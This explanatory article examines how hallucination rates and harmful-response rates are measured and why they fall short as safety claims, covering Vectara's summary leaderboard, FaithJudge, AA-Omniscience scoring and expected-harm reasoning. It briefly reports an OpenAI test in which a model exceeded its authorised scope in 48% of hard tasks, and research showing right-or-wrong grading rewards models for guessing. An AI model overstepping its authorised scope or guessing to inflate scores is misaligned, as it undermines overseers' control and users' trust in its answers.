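# Hallucination rates and harmful-response rates as safety claims about language models

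## What these percentages measure and what a safety claim needs

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes state falsehoods as fact and sometimes help people do harm. Developers and independent testing firms measure both tendencies, usually reporting each as a single percentage. A *hallucination rate* is the share of a set of claims, answers or responses in which a model presented something false or unsupported as fact. A *harmless-response rate* is the share of harmful test requests for which the model's reply did not facilitate the harm.

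The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) lists a hallucination rate of 6.26% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on tasks that draw on supplied documents. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives a harmless-response rate of 94.67% for the model on its own and 99.53% on Anthropic's chat site, where every conversation includes standing safety instructions.

Leaderboards rank many models on one test. System cards, in which developers report test results at release, contain dozens of rates broken down by topic, and launch announcements highlight one or two. When OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model in May 2026, it announced 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than an earlier version on high-stakes prompts, according to AI Tools Verified's *OpenAI updates GPT‑5.5 Instant with fewer hallucinations and new controls* (2026). A month later, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos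 5* (2026) reported that the new model's safeguards stepped in during under 5% of sessions, and acknowledged that they would sometimes catch harmless requests.

Someone deciding whether to rely on a system wants to know whether its errors will hurt anyone. To judge that from a hallucination rate or a harmful-response rate, they also need to know which errors the tester counted, how serious those errors are, and whether anybody catches them before they do damage.

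### What counts as a hallucination

A hallucination is a statement that a model presents as fact but that is unsupported by the source it was given, or false. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a simple example of each. In the first, an article reports that the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, but a model's summary says the agency rejected it. A reader can find this error by comparing the summary with the article. In the second, a model working without a source document writes that hunters drove the Parisian Tiger to extinction in 1885. No such animal ever existed, but a reader would have to check outside sources to find that out.

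Researchers call output that contradicts a supplied text an *intrinsic* hallucination, or a failure of *faithfulness*. *Hallucination to Truth* (2025) uses *factuality* to mean correctness judged against real-world knowledge. If an article is wrong, a faithful summary of it can be false.

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) counts a model's unaided answer as a hallucination only if it is inconsistent with the model's training data. A model that repeats a mistake from its training text therefore has a factuality problem but has not hallucinated. Bang and colleagues argue that an outside standard of truth is hard to fix, partly because facts change and people dispute them. They also argue that the two problems need different remedies, since a model that learns to decline when unsure will hallucinate less without knowing anything more. The distinction makes no difference to a reader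 who acts on a false answer. It is also hard to apply, because outsiders rarely know what text a developer used. Bang and colleagues had to assume that most advanced models had Wikipedia in their training data, and drew their test questions from it.

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) argues that every test assumes a reference "world" that settles what is true, such as a source document or a knowledge base, and a rule for cases where sources conflict. Suppose an article names a company's former chief executive as the current one, and a model's summary corrects the name without saying so. The correction counts as a hallucination if the test's world is the article, but as a correct answer if that world is an up-to-date database. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) also finds that the choice of definition affects what a benchmark measures.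 If one model is scored on a summarising test and another on a quiz without documents, a reader therefore cannot treat the gap between their rates as a difference between the models.

### Harmful responses and refusals

A *harmful response* facilitates the harm a request aimed at, for instance by supplying working instructions. In a *refusal*, the model declines the request. A model can also avoid a harmful response by steering the person towards something safe, and Anthropic's test credits either approach. An *over-refusal* is the refusal of an acceptable request, such as a pharmacist's question about overdoses. *Abstention* differs from refusal in that the model declines because it does not know the answer, whatever the subject.

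A model that refused every request would have a perfect harmless-response rate but be useless. Anthropic therefore also tests models on acceptable requests about sensitive subjects and reports the share they decline, called the over-refusal rate. One rate can improve while the other worsens. In coding tests related to cybersecurity, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, but also over-refused more often.

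### Graders and denominators

A *grader*, either a person or a model, decides whether a response counts as an error or as harmful. Graders are often models because test sets can run to thousands of responses. On Vectara's leaderboard for summaries, a detection model scores each summary between 0 and 1, and Vectara counts anything below 0.5 as a hallucination. Graders make mistakes. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) describes a newer judge that Vectara built because of the limitations of existing detectors. This judge is a language model that works from a pool of hallucinations that people have already marked up. Reference answers can also be wrong. Bang and colleagues had a language model write both the questions and the reference answers for one of their tests, and 2.8% of the answers they checked were incorrect.

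The choice of *denominator*, the set of cases that a rate is a share of, can reverse a ranking. Bang and colleagues put 5,000 short factual questions to thirteen models, most of them from 2024, and defined the hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model did not refuse. By this measure, Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B did slightly worse than OpenAI's GPT-4o, at 48.37% against 45.15%. But Llama refused 83% of the questions and GPT-4o only 4%, so out of all 5,000 questions, Llama got about 8% wrong and GPT-4o about 43%. GPT-4o also gave more right answers, 53% against 9%. Which model is preferable depends on how harmful a wrong answer is compared with no answer, and neither rate accounts for that.

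A similar problem arose when testers scored Claude Fable 5, whose safeguards pass some queries to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis included the weaker model's answers in Fable 5's score. Another firm, Vals AI, published two sets of scores, one that included those answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure.

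### Reliability and safety

An accurate rate describes the model's *reliability*, which is how often it errs under the conditions of the test. Safety engineers, who study accidents in aircraft, chemical plants and medical equipment, reserve the word *safety* for whether errors lead to harm.

ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices and medical software, defines risk as the "combination of the probability of occurrence of harm and the severity of that harm" (ISO, 2019). Harm means injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and a hazardous situation is one that exposes people, property or the environment to a hazard. If a model writes a tenfold overdose into a patient's notes, the wrong number is a hazard. It becomes a hazardous situation when a nurse is about to act on the note,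 and harm when the patient receives the drug and falls ill. A hallucination rate measures how often a model makes such errors, not how often they lead to harm, which is the probability in ISO's definition.

Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who has worked on software in safety-critical systems for nearly forty years, argues that a completely reliable system can still be unsafe. In a column for Communications of the ACM, she notes that a gun is equally reliable in a large deserted area and in a crowded mall, but firing it in the mall is unsafe. A chemical plant can reliably make its product while polluting its surroundings. Similarly, the software in the Ariane 4 rocket's inertial reference system was safe in that rocket, but its reuse in Ariane 5 led to an explosion.

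Slides by Leveson describe battery fires on the Boeing 787 in which all the software met its requirements, but the requirements were unsafe. One module monitored the battery bay for smoke and controlled the fans and ducts that would vent it overboard. A separate power unit monitored the battery and, when its voltage was low, shut down various electronics, including the ventilation. During the fires, this shutdown left the smoke with no route out of the aircraft.

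Leveson concludes that high reliability is not sufficient for safety. She holds that it is not necessary either, because a well-designed system can stop a faulty part from doing damage. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) applies both points to AI. It says that a system can be safe even with an unreliable model if other checks keep bad outputs from becoming hazards, and that a reliable model does not guarantee a safe system. According to *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), people discussing AI routinely overlook that accidents can happen without any component failing.

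Some reliability engineers don't separate reliability from safety so sharply. *Is There a Direct Correlation Between Reliability & Safety?*, by a practitioner with more than thirty years in the field, accepts that a reliable operation can be unsafe but argues that it is inherently safer than an unreliable one because it has fewer stops, restarts and unexpected situations. That seems right if nothing else about a system changes, since fewer errors should then mean less harm. But when a hospital or a law firm replaces one AI system with another, other things usually change too, including the kinds of mistake the system makes and how closely people check its output.

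### Expected harm

A formula shows what has to join the error rate before it bears on safety:

**Expected harm = number of uses × Σ (rate × severity × chance of going undetected)**

The sum (Σ) runs over the types of error that a system makes. The *number of uses* is how many answers people get from the system, so an error too rare to show up in a test can still happen every day in a popular product. The *rate* is the share of those answers that contain that type of error. Testers have to measure it under conditions like those of actual use, which is hard when they have picked their questions for difficulty.

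*Severity* is how bad the consequence is if the error takes effect. It needs a common scale, such as money, days of illness or a rough ranking. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) cites one attempt at such a scale. Researchers adapted MIL-STD-882E, a US military standard for system safety, and defined new severity categories for harms from language models that other software calls.

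The *chance of going undetected* is the probability that no user or reviewer notices the error in time. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) gives an example in which a person and an AI look for the same hazards. The person misses 20% of them and the AI misses 30%. If their misses are unrelated, both overlook the same hazard 6% of the time (0.2 × 0.3), so even an AI with a mediocre score cuts the failures from 20% to 6% as a second check. If the AI overlooks everything that the person overlooks, the failures stay at 20%. The gain also depends on the person acting on the AI's prompts and not growing complacent.

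An invented example shows how these terms can overturn a ranking. Two systems each give 1,000 answers.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 20 | 40 |
| Serious errors among them | 4 | 2 |
| Serious errors that readers catch | 1 | 1 |
| Serious errors that take effect | 3 | 1 |

System A's error rate is 2% and system B's is 4%, but three times as many serious errors take effect with A as with B. In the formula, serious errors contribute 1,000 × 0.004 × 0.75 = 3 for A and 1,000 × 0.002 × 0.5 = 1 for B, each multiplied by the severity of a serious error.

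Minor errors also do harm, and A makes 16 of them to B's 38. If readers catch none of these and each does one unit of harm, the two systems do equal harm when a serious error is 11 times as bad as a minor one. If it is worse than that, A does more harm. For a tool that drafts marketing copy, a serious error may well be less than 11 times as bad as a minor one, and A, which has the lower error rate, would then be the better choice. For a tool that drafts prescriptions, a ratio that low is hard to believe. The counts of serious errors, 4 for A and 2 for B, are also so small that their order could easily reverse in the next 1,000 answers. Because serious errors are rare, measuring their rate takes far more data than measuring the overall error rate.

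Leveson would object to using the formula at all, because she thinks engineers should stop pretending that probabilistic estimates of safety have anything to do with reality. She reports that in virtually every accident she has examined, the system's risk assessment had ruled the accident out. Most such assessments cover only random hardware failures, treat them as independent, and leave out accidents that arise when working parts interact. The formula shares some of this weakness, since it has no term for a correct answer that leads to harm because somebody used it in the wrong place. It is more useful as a list of what a safety claim has to address than as a way to calculate risk. Developers sometimes argue along these lines. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), for example, makes separate claims about the expected harm from models acting against their developers' intentions and about whether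 safeguards would limit catastrophic harm.

### What a plain rate is good for

If the uses, the severity of errors and the readers stay the same, a lower error rate means less expected harm, and a good test can measure that rate cheaply and repeatably. Bang and colleagues generated new questions for each of three runs of their short-answer test. A model's results varied by about one percentage point on average, and the ranking of the models stayed the same. On the FaithJudge leaderboard, Gemini 2.5 Flash has a hallucination rate of 6.26%, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B has a rate of 20.74%. Both models were given the same test and graded the same way, and a gap that wide is useful to anyone choosing between them for work with documents.

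Plain rates also show when a new version has become worse. Without a system prompt (the standing instructions that a product adds), Claude Fable 5.1's harmless-response rate was almost two percentage points below that of the previous release, Claude Opus 5. A drop of that size is hard to spot in a handful of conversations. Anthropic traced most of it to requests about illegal substances.

Rates on narrow tasks can show developers what to improve. *HalluWorld* (2026) tests models in grid worlds, chess games and computer terminals, where the tester knows the complete truth. Leading models made almost no errors about what they could observe directly, but they did make errors when they had to remember earlier observations or predict the result of an action.

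Even a perfect score on a safety test applies only to the conditions tested. OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a test of whether a model exceeds its authorised scope when given a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 0%. In a revision six days after publication, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautioned that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

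Comparing versions also requires using the same test, and developers keep changing their tests. Anthropic notes that the scores for older models in the Fable 5.1 card differ from those in earlier cards because of routine updates to its evaluations. Progress from one model to the next is therefore better measured with figures from the same document.

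## Vectara's leaderboard for summaries

Vectara, which sells software for answering questions from a customer's own documents, has published a leaderboard of language models' hallucination rates since 2023. Every rate comes from one task, summarising a supplied text.

Vectara gives a model a set of articles and tells it to summarise each one using only the information in that article. A second, fairly small model, the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM), is trained to spot unsupported statements and scores how well each summary agrees with its article. The first model's hallucination rate is the percentage of its summaries that score below 0.5 out of 1.

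When a model declines to summarise an article, Vectara leaves that article out of the model's hallucination rate. It reports the share of articles the model did summarise as its *answer rate*. A model can therefore lower its hallucination rate by declining hard articles. Suppose a model would hallucinate in 100 of 1,000 summaries, including 30 of the 50 for the hardest articles. If it declines those 50, its hallucination rate drops from 10% to 7.4% (70 of 950). Its answer rate is then 95%, just enough to qualify for Vectara's chart of the 25 best models. An earlier version of the leaderboard avoided this problem. It scored only the 831 of 1,000 documents that every model had summarised, according to Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard*.

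Vectara chose summaries because a tester can check them against the article without knowing what text the model learned from. The task also resembles *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), in which a product searches a set of documents and a model writes an answer from the results. Vectara says it uses a model as the grader because human graders could not keep up with new releases and outsiders could not rerun the graders' work. It adds that detecting hallucinations is much easier than building a model that never produces them.

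Those are sound reasons for testing faithfulness this way. Vectara also calls the summary rate a good analogue for models' overall truthfulness. That is harder to accept, because a model can summarise an article faithfully and still invent an answer when it has no article to work from. Closed-book tests measure that failing separately.

Vectara has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells access to HHEM and to a tool that corrects hallucinations. Its announcement of the current leaderboard ends by offering both. It has also ranked its own model, Mockingbird-2-Echo, which was fifth in August 2025 with a hallucination rate of 0.9%. That doesn't make the figures wrong, and Vectara has published unflattering results about its own detector. But it chooses the articles, the detector and the threshold. It also keeps the current articles private, which makes it harder for developers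 to train their models on the test but stops outsiders from checking the scores.

### The change of articles in late 2025

The old articles were mostly news stories and encyclopedia entries, with a median length of about 217 words. 25 models had hallucination rates below 2% on these articles by 12 August 2025. With 831 documents, 0.6% is about 5 flagged summaries and 1.4% is about 12, so the order near the top depended partly on chance. Vectara cited how close the scores were as a reason for building a new test.

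The new set has more than 7,700 articles in ten fields, including law, medicine and finance. Some are as long as 32,000 tokens, or roughly 24,000 English words. Vectara classes about half of the articles as highly complex. One example is a passage from a technical manual on how a chip selects its boot mode. Models hallucinated more often on complex articles than on simple ones, and generally more often on longer articles.

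| Model | Old articles, August 2025 | New articles, late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Google Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 2.9% | 3.3% |
| OpenAI GPT-5 | 1.4% at high reasoning effort, 4.9% at minimal | above 10% |
| OpenAI gpt-oss-120b | 2.4% | above 10% |
| xAI Grok 4 | 4.8% | above 10% |

The models' rankings changed along with their hallucination rates. In August, GPT-5 at high effort was 13th and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was 44th. When the new leaderboard launched, Flash-Lite had the lowest rate of any model with an answer rate of at least 95%, while GPT-5's rate was above 10%. Google's newly released Gemini 3 Pro, which Vectara praised for its reasoning, had a rate of 13.6% and missed the top 25. Anyone who had used the August table to choose between GPT-5 and Flash-Lite for long technical documents would probably have picked the less faithful model.

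The harder articles probably explain most of the severalfold rise in GPT-5's measured hallucination rate over a few months, but Vectara also rewrote the prompt and may have changed the detector. Its August table used HHEM-2.1, while Vectara's *Hallucination Detection* names HHEM-2.3 as the version the leaderboard uses. A detector that catches more hallucinations will raise every model's rate even if the summaries stay the same.

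### How well the detector agrees with people

In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, researchers from Vectara and three universities compared HHEM-2.1-Open, the free version of the detector, with human judgements on four collections of summaries. They measured *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of bad summaries that the detector catches and the share of good ones that it passes. Random guessing would give 50%. When HHEM scored whole summaries, as it does on the leaderboard, its balanced accuracy was 76.6% on summaries by older models, 69.4% on summaries of meetings, 64.4% on a set of news summaries and only 52.6% on the fourth collection, FaithBench.

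FaithBench is an unrepresentative sample of HHEM's work, though, because it uses the 75 articles from Vectara's leaderboard whose summaries caused the most disagreement among several detectors, including HHEM. HHEM should do better on the easier summaries that make up most of a leaderboard. Larger models also struggled with FaithBench. Of those tested as judges without worked examples, OpenAI's o3-mini at high effort did best, reaching 68.8%.

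The commercial HHEM-2.3 is stronger than the free version by Vectara's own measurements. It caught at least 76% of the hallucinated news summaries at every article length, while the free version never caught more than 38%. It caught 59% of the hallucinated meeting summaries when the transcripts were short and 73% when they were long. Vectara does not state how many good meeting summaries HHEM-2.3 wrongly flagged, but its balanced accuracies of 77.9% and 86% imply false-alarm rates of about 2.8% and 1.2%.

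### How false alarms distort a low rate

A false-alarm rate of 2% sounds small, but when few summaries are bad, nearly all the others are chances for a false alarm. The reported rate is

**reported rate = (true rate × share of bad summaries caught) + ((1 − true rate) × share of good summaries wrongly flagged)**

If a model hallucinates in 1% of its summaries, and a detector catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the rest, then among 1,000 summaries the detector will flag 8 of the 10 bad ones and about 20 of the 990 good ones. The reported rate will be about 2.8%, nearly three times the true rate, and roughly seven in ten of the flagged summaries will be fine.

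With the same detector, a model whose true rate is 2% has a reported rate of about 3.6%, only slightly higher than the first model's, even though it hallucinates twice as often. A model that never hallucinated would still have a reported rate of 2%. At a true rate of about 9%, the false alarms and the missed hallucinations cancel out, and above that the detector undercounts hallucinations instead of overcounting them.

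HHEM cannot have raised that many false alarms on every model's summaries in the old test. The top model in August 2025, AntGroup's Finix-S1-32B, had a reported rate of 0.6%, so HHEM wrongly flagged at most about 0.6% of that model's good summaries. Missed hallucinations may have mattered more there. If a detector raised no false alarms but caught only 38% of bad summaries, a reported rate of 0.6% would mean a true rate of about 1.6%.

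Someone who knew both of the detector's error rates could work out the true rate from the reported one. They would need to measure those error rates on the same kinds of article and the same models' summaries, because a detector that does well on short news stories may do worse on contracts. If the detector has the same error rates for every model, it narrows the gaps between models but doesn't change their order. If it wrongly flags one model's paraphrasing more often than another's, the order can change too.

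Human annotators had marked up summaries by ten models for FaithBench, so the researchers could compare the order of Vectara's leaderboard with a human ranking. They counted inversions, which are pairs of models that two rankings place in opposite orders. The leaderboard had 16 inversions out of 45 possible pairs, fewer than the 22 or 23 expected from a random order, but it still disagreed with the annotators on about a third of the pairs. Some of the disagreement may be because FaithBench used a small set of unusually difficult articles.

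### FaithJudge

The same researchers built a newer judge, FaithJudge. They show it other models' summaries of the same article, already marked up by people, as examples of the mistakes models tend to make on that article. With o3-mini at high effort as the judge, FaithJudge reached a balanced accuracy of 84% on FaithBench, and its ranking of the ten models had 6 inversions instead of 16.

FaithJudge still makes many mistakes on these hard cases. Of the 396 summaries in which annotators found clear hallucinations, it passed 74, or 19%. Of the 203 they judged consistent, it flagged 27, or 13%. Some of these apparent mistakes may be the annotators' own, since the researchers noticed errors in the human labels.

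A language model used as a judge might favour its own summaries. The researchers tried three different models as judges and found little sign of this. With either o3-mini or Meta's Llama 4 Maverick as judge, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had the fewest hallucinations. With Gemini as judge, o3-mini came first with 29 hallucinated responses and Gemini second with 31.

Hallucination rates are much higher on FaithJudge's own leaderboard, where o3-mini at high effort has a rate of 12.52%, compared with 0.8% on the old Vectara leaderboard. The two rates are calculated over different sets of responses. FaithJudge's leaderboard includes answers to questions and descriptions of businesses as well as summaries, and it counts invalid responses as hallucinations, whereas Vectara's excludes refusals. Much of FaithJudge's material is also a *challenge set*, test prompts chosen because models tend to fail on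 them. Besides FaithBench, it uses a collection that the researchers filtered to keep only sources that had led at least one model to hallucinate. Its rates are useful for comparing models on difficult material, but they are a poor guide to how often a model hallucinates in ordinary work.

FaithJudge also needs people to mark up several summaries of each article before it can judge a new summary of that article. Doing that for 7,700 articles, some as long as a short book, would be expensive. HHEM doesn't need this preparation, which is a large part of its appeal for a leaderboard that adds new models as they come out.

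### What the score leaves out

Even a perfect detector would only show whether a summary agrees with its article, not whether the summary is true. FaithBench's annotators used a separate label, "benign", for details absent from the article but supported by general knowledge. FaithJudge flagged 34 of the 84 summaries with that label. This is reasonable for a test of faithfulness, but it would confuse a reader who only wanted to know whether a summary was true.

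Omissions do not count either. A summary of a drug leaflet could leave out the allergy warning and still be consistent with the leaflet. Vectara acknowledges that a program that copied sentences from the article would have a hallucination rate of zero, and it advises against using the rate on its own. The current prompt limits a summary to 20% of the article's length, which rules out copying the whole text but also forces the model to leave most of it out. The hallucination rate does not measure whether the summary keeps the important parts.

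The hallucination rate is the share of summaries with any invented detail, so a summary with one counts the same as a summary with five. Longer summaries also give a model more chances to make an error. In August 2025, models' average summary lengths ranged from about 21 words to more than 200. Vectara publishes these lengths beside the rates.

The rate also counts trivial and dangerous errors equally. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* gives an example from a news story about an explosion at a chemical plant. The article called the plant's product "reportedly carcinogenic", but xAI's Grok 3 dropped "reportedly" in its summary. It also changed "no reports of casualties" from an earlier explosion to "no casualties". FaithJudge marked the summary as inconsistent, as it would have if Grok had invented a death toll. On Vectara's leaderboard, too, a summary with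 a wrong date from a sports report counts the same as one with a wrong dose from a medical article. Researchers who study clinical notes often grade errors by severity, but Vectara's rate does not include severity. Vectara breaks the rate down by field for some models, which helps a hospital see how often a model errs on medical articles, but not how many of those errors could hurt a patient.

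## The AA-Omniscience leaderboard and the choice to guess or abstain

The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs AA-Omniscience, a quiz that models answer without source documents. When a model lacks an answer, it can guess or abstain, and that choice heavily affects its scores.

The original quiz, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains: business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions from sources that Artificial Analysis judged authoritative, such as official documentation, and then revised or removed the flawed ones. The question "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has many possible answers, so GPT-5 narrowed it to ask for a 2020 Privy Council case. It removed a question about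 the date of the last change to the Python 3.13 documentation because it tested knowledge of a web page rather than of Python.

Jackson and colleagues wanted questions that only an expert could answer, and tested them on models from many developers to make sure they were hard enough. A model's error rate on everyday questions could therefore be much lower. The models also answer without a search tool, although many products now include one. Jackson and colleagues respond that a model needs some knowledge to search well. If a user asks about "MCP", for instance, the model has to infer that this probably means the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to software, before it can look it up.

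The instructions call for a bare answer and state that admitting ignorance is better than being wrong. Another model then grades each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. For a question that asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, the reference answer is 24.8 million Btu per short ton, so "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. The grading can be strict, as in a question about which version of the NumPy software library introduced a feature, where the grader is told to mark "1.5" as incorrect because the reference answer is "1.5.0".

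### Three scores from the same answers

Artificial Analysis calculates three scores from these grades. The formulas use *c* for the number of correct answers, *p* for partially correct answers, *i* for incorrect answers and *a* for abstentions.

**Accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)**

**Hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)**

**Omniscience Index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)**

Accuracy and the index are calculated over all the questions, but the denominator of the hallucination rate leaves out every question that the model got right. The rate is meant to show how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't have the right one. To find how often the model is wrong across the whole quiz, a reader has to combine two of the scores:

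**share of all questions answered wrongly = (1 − accuracy) × hallucination rate**

Suppose one model answers 60% of the questions correctly and guesses wrongly on 59% of the rest, while a more cautious model answers only 20% correctly and guesses wrongly on 30% of the rest. Neither gives partially correct answers.

| Out of 1,000 questions | Knowledgeable model | Cautious model |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 600 | 200 |
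| Wrong | 236 | 240 |
| Abstained | 164 | 560 |
| Published hallucination rate | 59% | 30% |
| Wrong answers as a share of answers given | 28% | 55% |

Both models are wrong on about 24% of all questions. The cautious one looks twice as good by hallucination rate, but it gives a third as many right answers, and more than half of its answers are wrong.

Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate in Artificial Analysis' launch announcement, *AA-Omniscience* (2025). It answered 16% of the questions correctly and gave wrong answers to 26% of the rest, which is its hallucination rate. It was therefore wrong on about 22% of all the questions, more than it got right. A model that abstained on every question would have a hallucination rate of 0%.

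The rate can also rise when a model improves. If the knowledgeable model learned the answers to 100 of the questions it used to decline, it would get 700 right and still get 236 wrong. Its hallucination rate would rise from 59% to 79%, because the same 236 errors would be a share of 300 questions instead of 400.

The hallucination rate is still useful for seeing how a model behaves when it can't answer correctly. Jackson and colleagues suggest that models like Haiku, which answer few questions correctly but often abstain instead of guessing, may suit products that can pass a question to another tool. An abstention can then trigger a search, while a wrong guess may go straight to the user. The measure is imperfect even for this purpose, because a lucky guess counts as knowledge and a wrong answer based on good evidence counts the same as a wild guess.

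### Version 1.1 and the autumn 2026 results

When the quiz launched in November 2025, only three of 36 models had an index above zero, meaning the others gave more wrong answers than right. Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8. Google's Gemini 3 Pro soon overtook it with 13, mainly by answering more questions correctly, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*.

Scores rose so much over the following year that Artificial Analysis replaced the question set in October 2026 with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* explains that the firm dropped questions that had become too easy, along with 600 that it had published, then added new ones and corrected some that were ambiguous or mistaken. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna replaced Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as the grader, and the index is now called the net score.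 Artificial Analysis warns against comparing scores across versions.

The table shows results on version 1.1, each at the model's highest effort setting.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | about 2% | 4% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | about 5% | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | about 17% | 50% | 48 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | probably 68% or more | probably 19% or less | 59% | probably 49 or more |

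The figures for the Gemini models and Opus 5.5 come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) or are calculated from its figures using the formulas. For example, a hallucination rate of 50% and a net score of 48 imply an accuracy of about 65% for Opus 5.5. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists a similar accuracy, 66%, for the same model at a lower effort setting.

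Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives GPT-6.2 Astra's hallucination rate and ranks the model second in accuracy, behind Claude Fable 5.2. The previous leader, Claude Fable 5.1, was 68% accurate, so GPT-6.2 Astra presumably does at least as well. If so, it is wrong on at most about 19% of all questions. That is roughly four times as many as Gemini 4 Carbon, although GPT-6.2 Astra's hallucination rate is more than five times as high. GPT-6.2 Astra also gets at least ten percentage points more of the questions right.

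Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, although the Tom's Hardware headline for Martindale's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) described Carbon as the model least likely to hallucinate. Carbon led on the net score because its accuracy was ten points higher than Argon's and it made only slightly more errors.

Argon's own rate depends heavily on the questions and the grader. It was 15% in September on the old version, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Four weeks later, on version 1.1, it was 4%, with accuracy only two points lower. The rate for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra hardly changed, from 51% to 50%. One possible explanation is that when a model seldom guesses, a large share of its "wrong" answers are to questions with faulty reference answers, so correcting those questions lowers its rate the most. The change of grader may also have contributed.

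### More right answers and more wrong ones

Developers use the quiz too. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports results on the public sample of AA-Omniscience questions. It tested Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards, which had a net score of 0.57, or 57 on Artificial Analysis' scale. That was slightly below the score of its predecessor, Mythos 5, but within the margin of error.

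Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than the other model, however, and gave more correct and more incorrect answers. Anthropic mentions this in the card's executive summary, which is helpful because the difference isn't visible from the net score alone. A model that got 62% of questions right and 5% wrong would have a net score of 57, and so would one that got 75% right and 18% wrong. Someone preparing for a pub quiz would want the second model, but a pharmacist without time to check the answers might well want the first.

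Artificial Analysis later gave Fable 5.1 a net score of 46 on version 1.1. Its accuracy was 68%, so it was wrong on about 22% of the questions, and its hallucination rate was about 69%. The drop from 57 doesn't show that the model got worse, because the questions were different and Artificial Analysis let Fable 5.1's safeguards pass some of them to a weaker model. Developers may also have trained on the public questions, intentionally or not.

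### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Adam Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (September 2025) that the usual way of scoring tests encourages models to make things up. Part of the paper is a theorem about why models get rare facts wrong in the first place, and the rest is about why they keep guessing after developers have trained them to be helpful and honest.

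Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an abstention, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. A model asked for a stranger's birthday has about a 1 in 365 chance of a point if it names a date and no chance if it says it doesn't know. Over thousands of questions, a model that always guesses will outscore an equally knowledgeable one that abstains when unsure. Developers who choose between versions of a model by test score will therefore tend to pick the one that guesses. Kalai and colleagues found that nearly all the popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining.

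Their remedy is to take points off for wrong answers, as some school exams do. If a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −*k*, a model that has a probability *p* of being right can expect

**expected score from answering = p − k × (1 − p)**

This is above zero, and so better than abstaining, only when *p* is greater than *k* / (1 + *k*), which is the confidence threshold for that penalty.

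| Penalty for a wrong answer | Answer only if more confident than |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% (always guess) |
| 0.5 | 33% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

If a model is 30% sure of its answer to each of 100 questions and guesses on all of them, it will get about 30 right and 70 wrong. With no penalty for wrong answers, it gains about 30 points, but with a penalty of 1 point for each, it loses about 40 overall. Kalai and colleagues want test instructions to state the confidence threshold for answering, so that models can adjust to it and testers can check whether they do.

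AA-Omniscience follows part of this advice. The index has a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, so a model does best by answering whenever it is more than 50% sure. But the instructions tell the model only that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, which it could reasonably take to mean that it should abstain unless it is 90% sure. If it was 70% sure of its answer to each of 100 questions, it would abstain and score 0, whereas answering them all would score about 40. Some of the difference between models' scores may come from how they interpret that instruction.

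### Objections to a single penalty

Choosing a penalty also means judging how bad errors are. With a penalty of 1, one wrong answer cancels out one right answer, whether the question is about a drug, a statute or a Python library. Few doctors would accept advice on a dose from someone who was 51% sure of it, but somebody brainstorming for a history podcast might be glad of an answer that was only 40% likely to be right, since they would look it up anyway.

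The September results for Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra show how much the penalty for wrong answers can affect the ranking. On the old version of the quiz, Artificial Analysis gave them nearly equal index scores, 42 and 43. Argon was right on 50% of the questions and wrong on about 7.5%, while GPT-6 Astra was right on 63% and wrong on about 19%. If the penalty were 0.5 per wrong answer, GPT-6 Astra would lead by about 54 to 46. If it were 3, Argon would lead by about 28 to 6.

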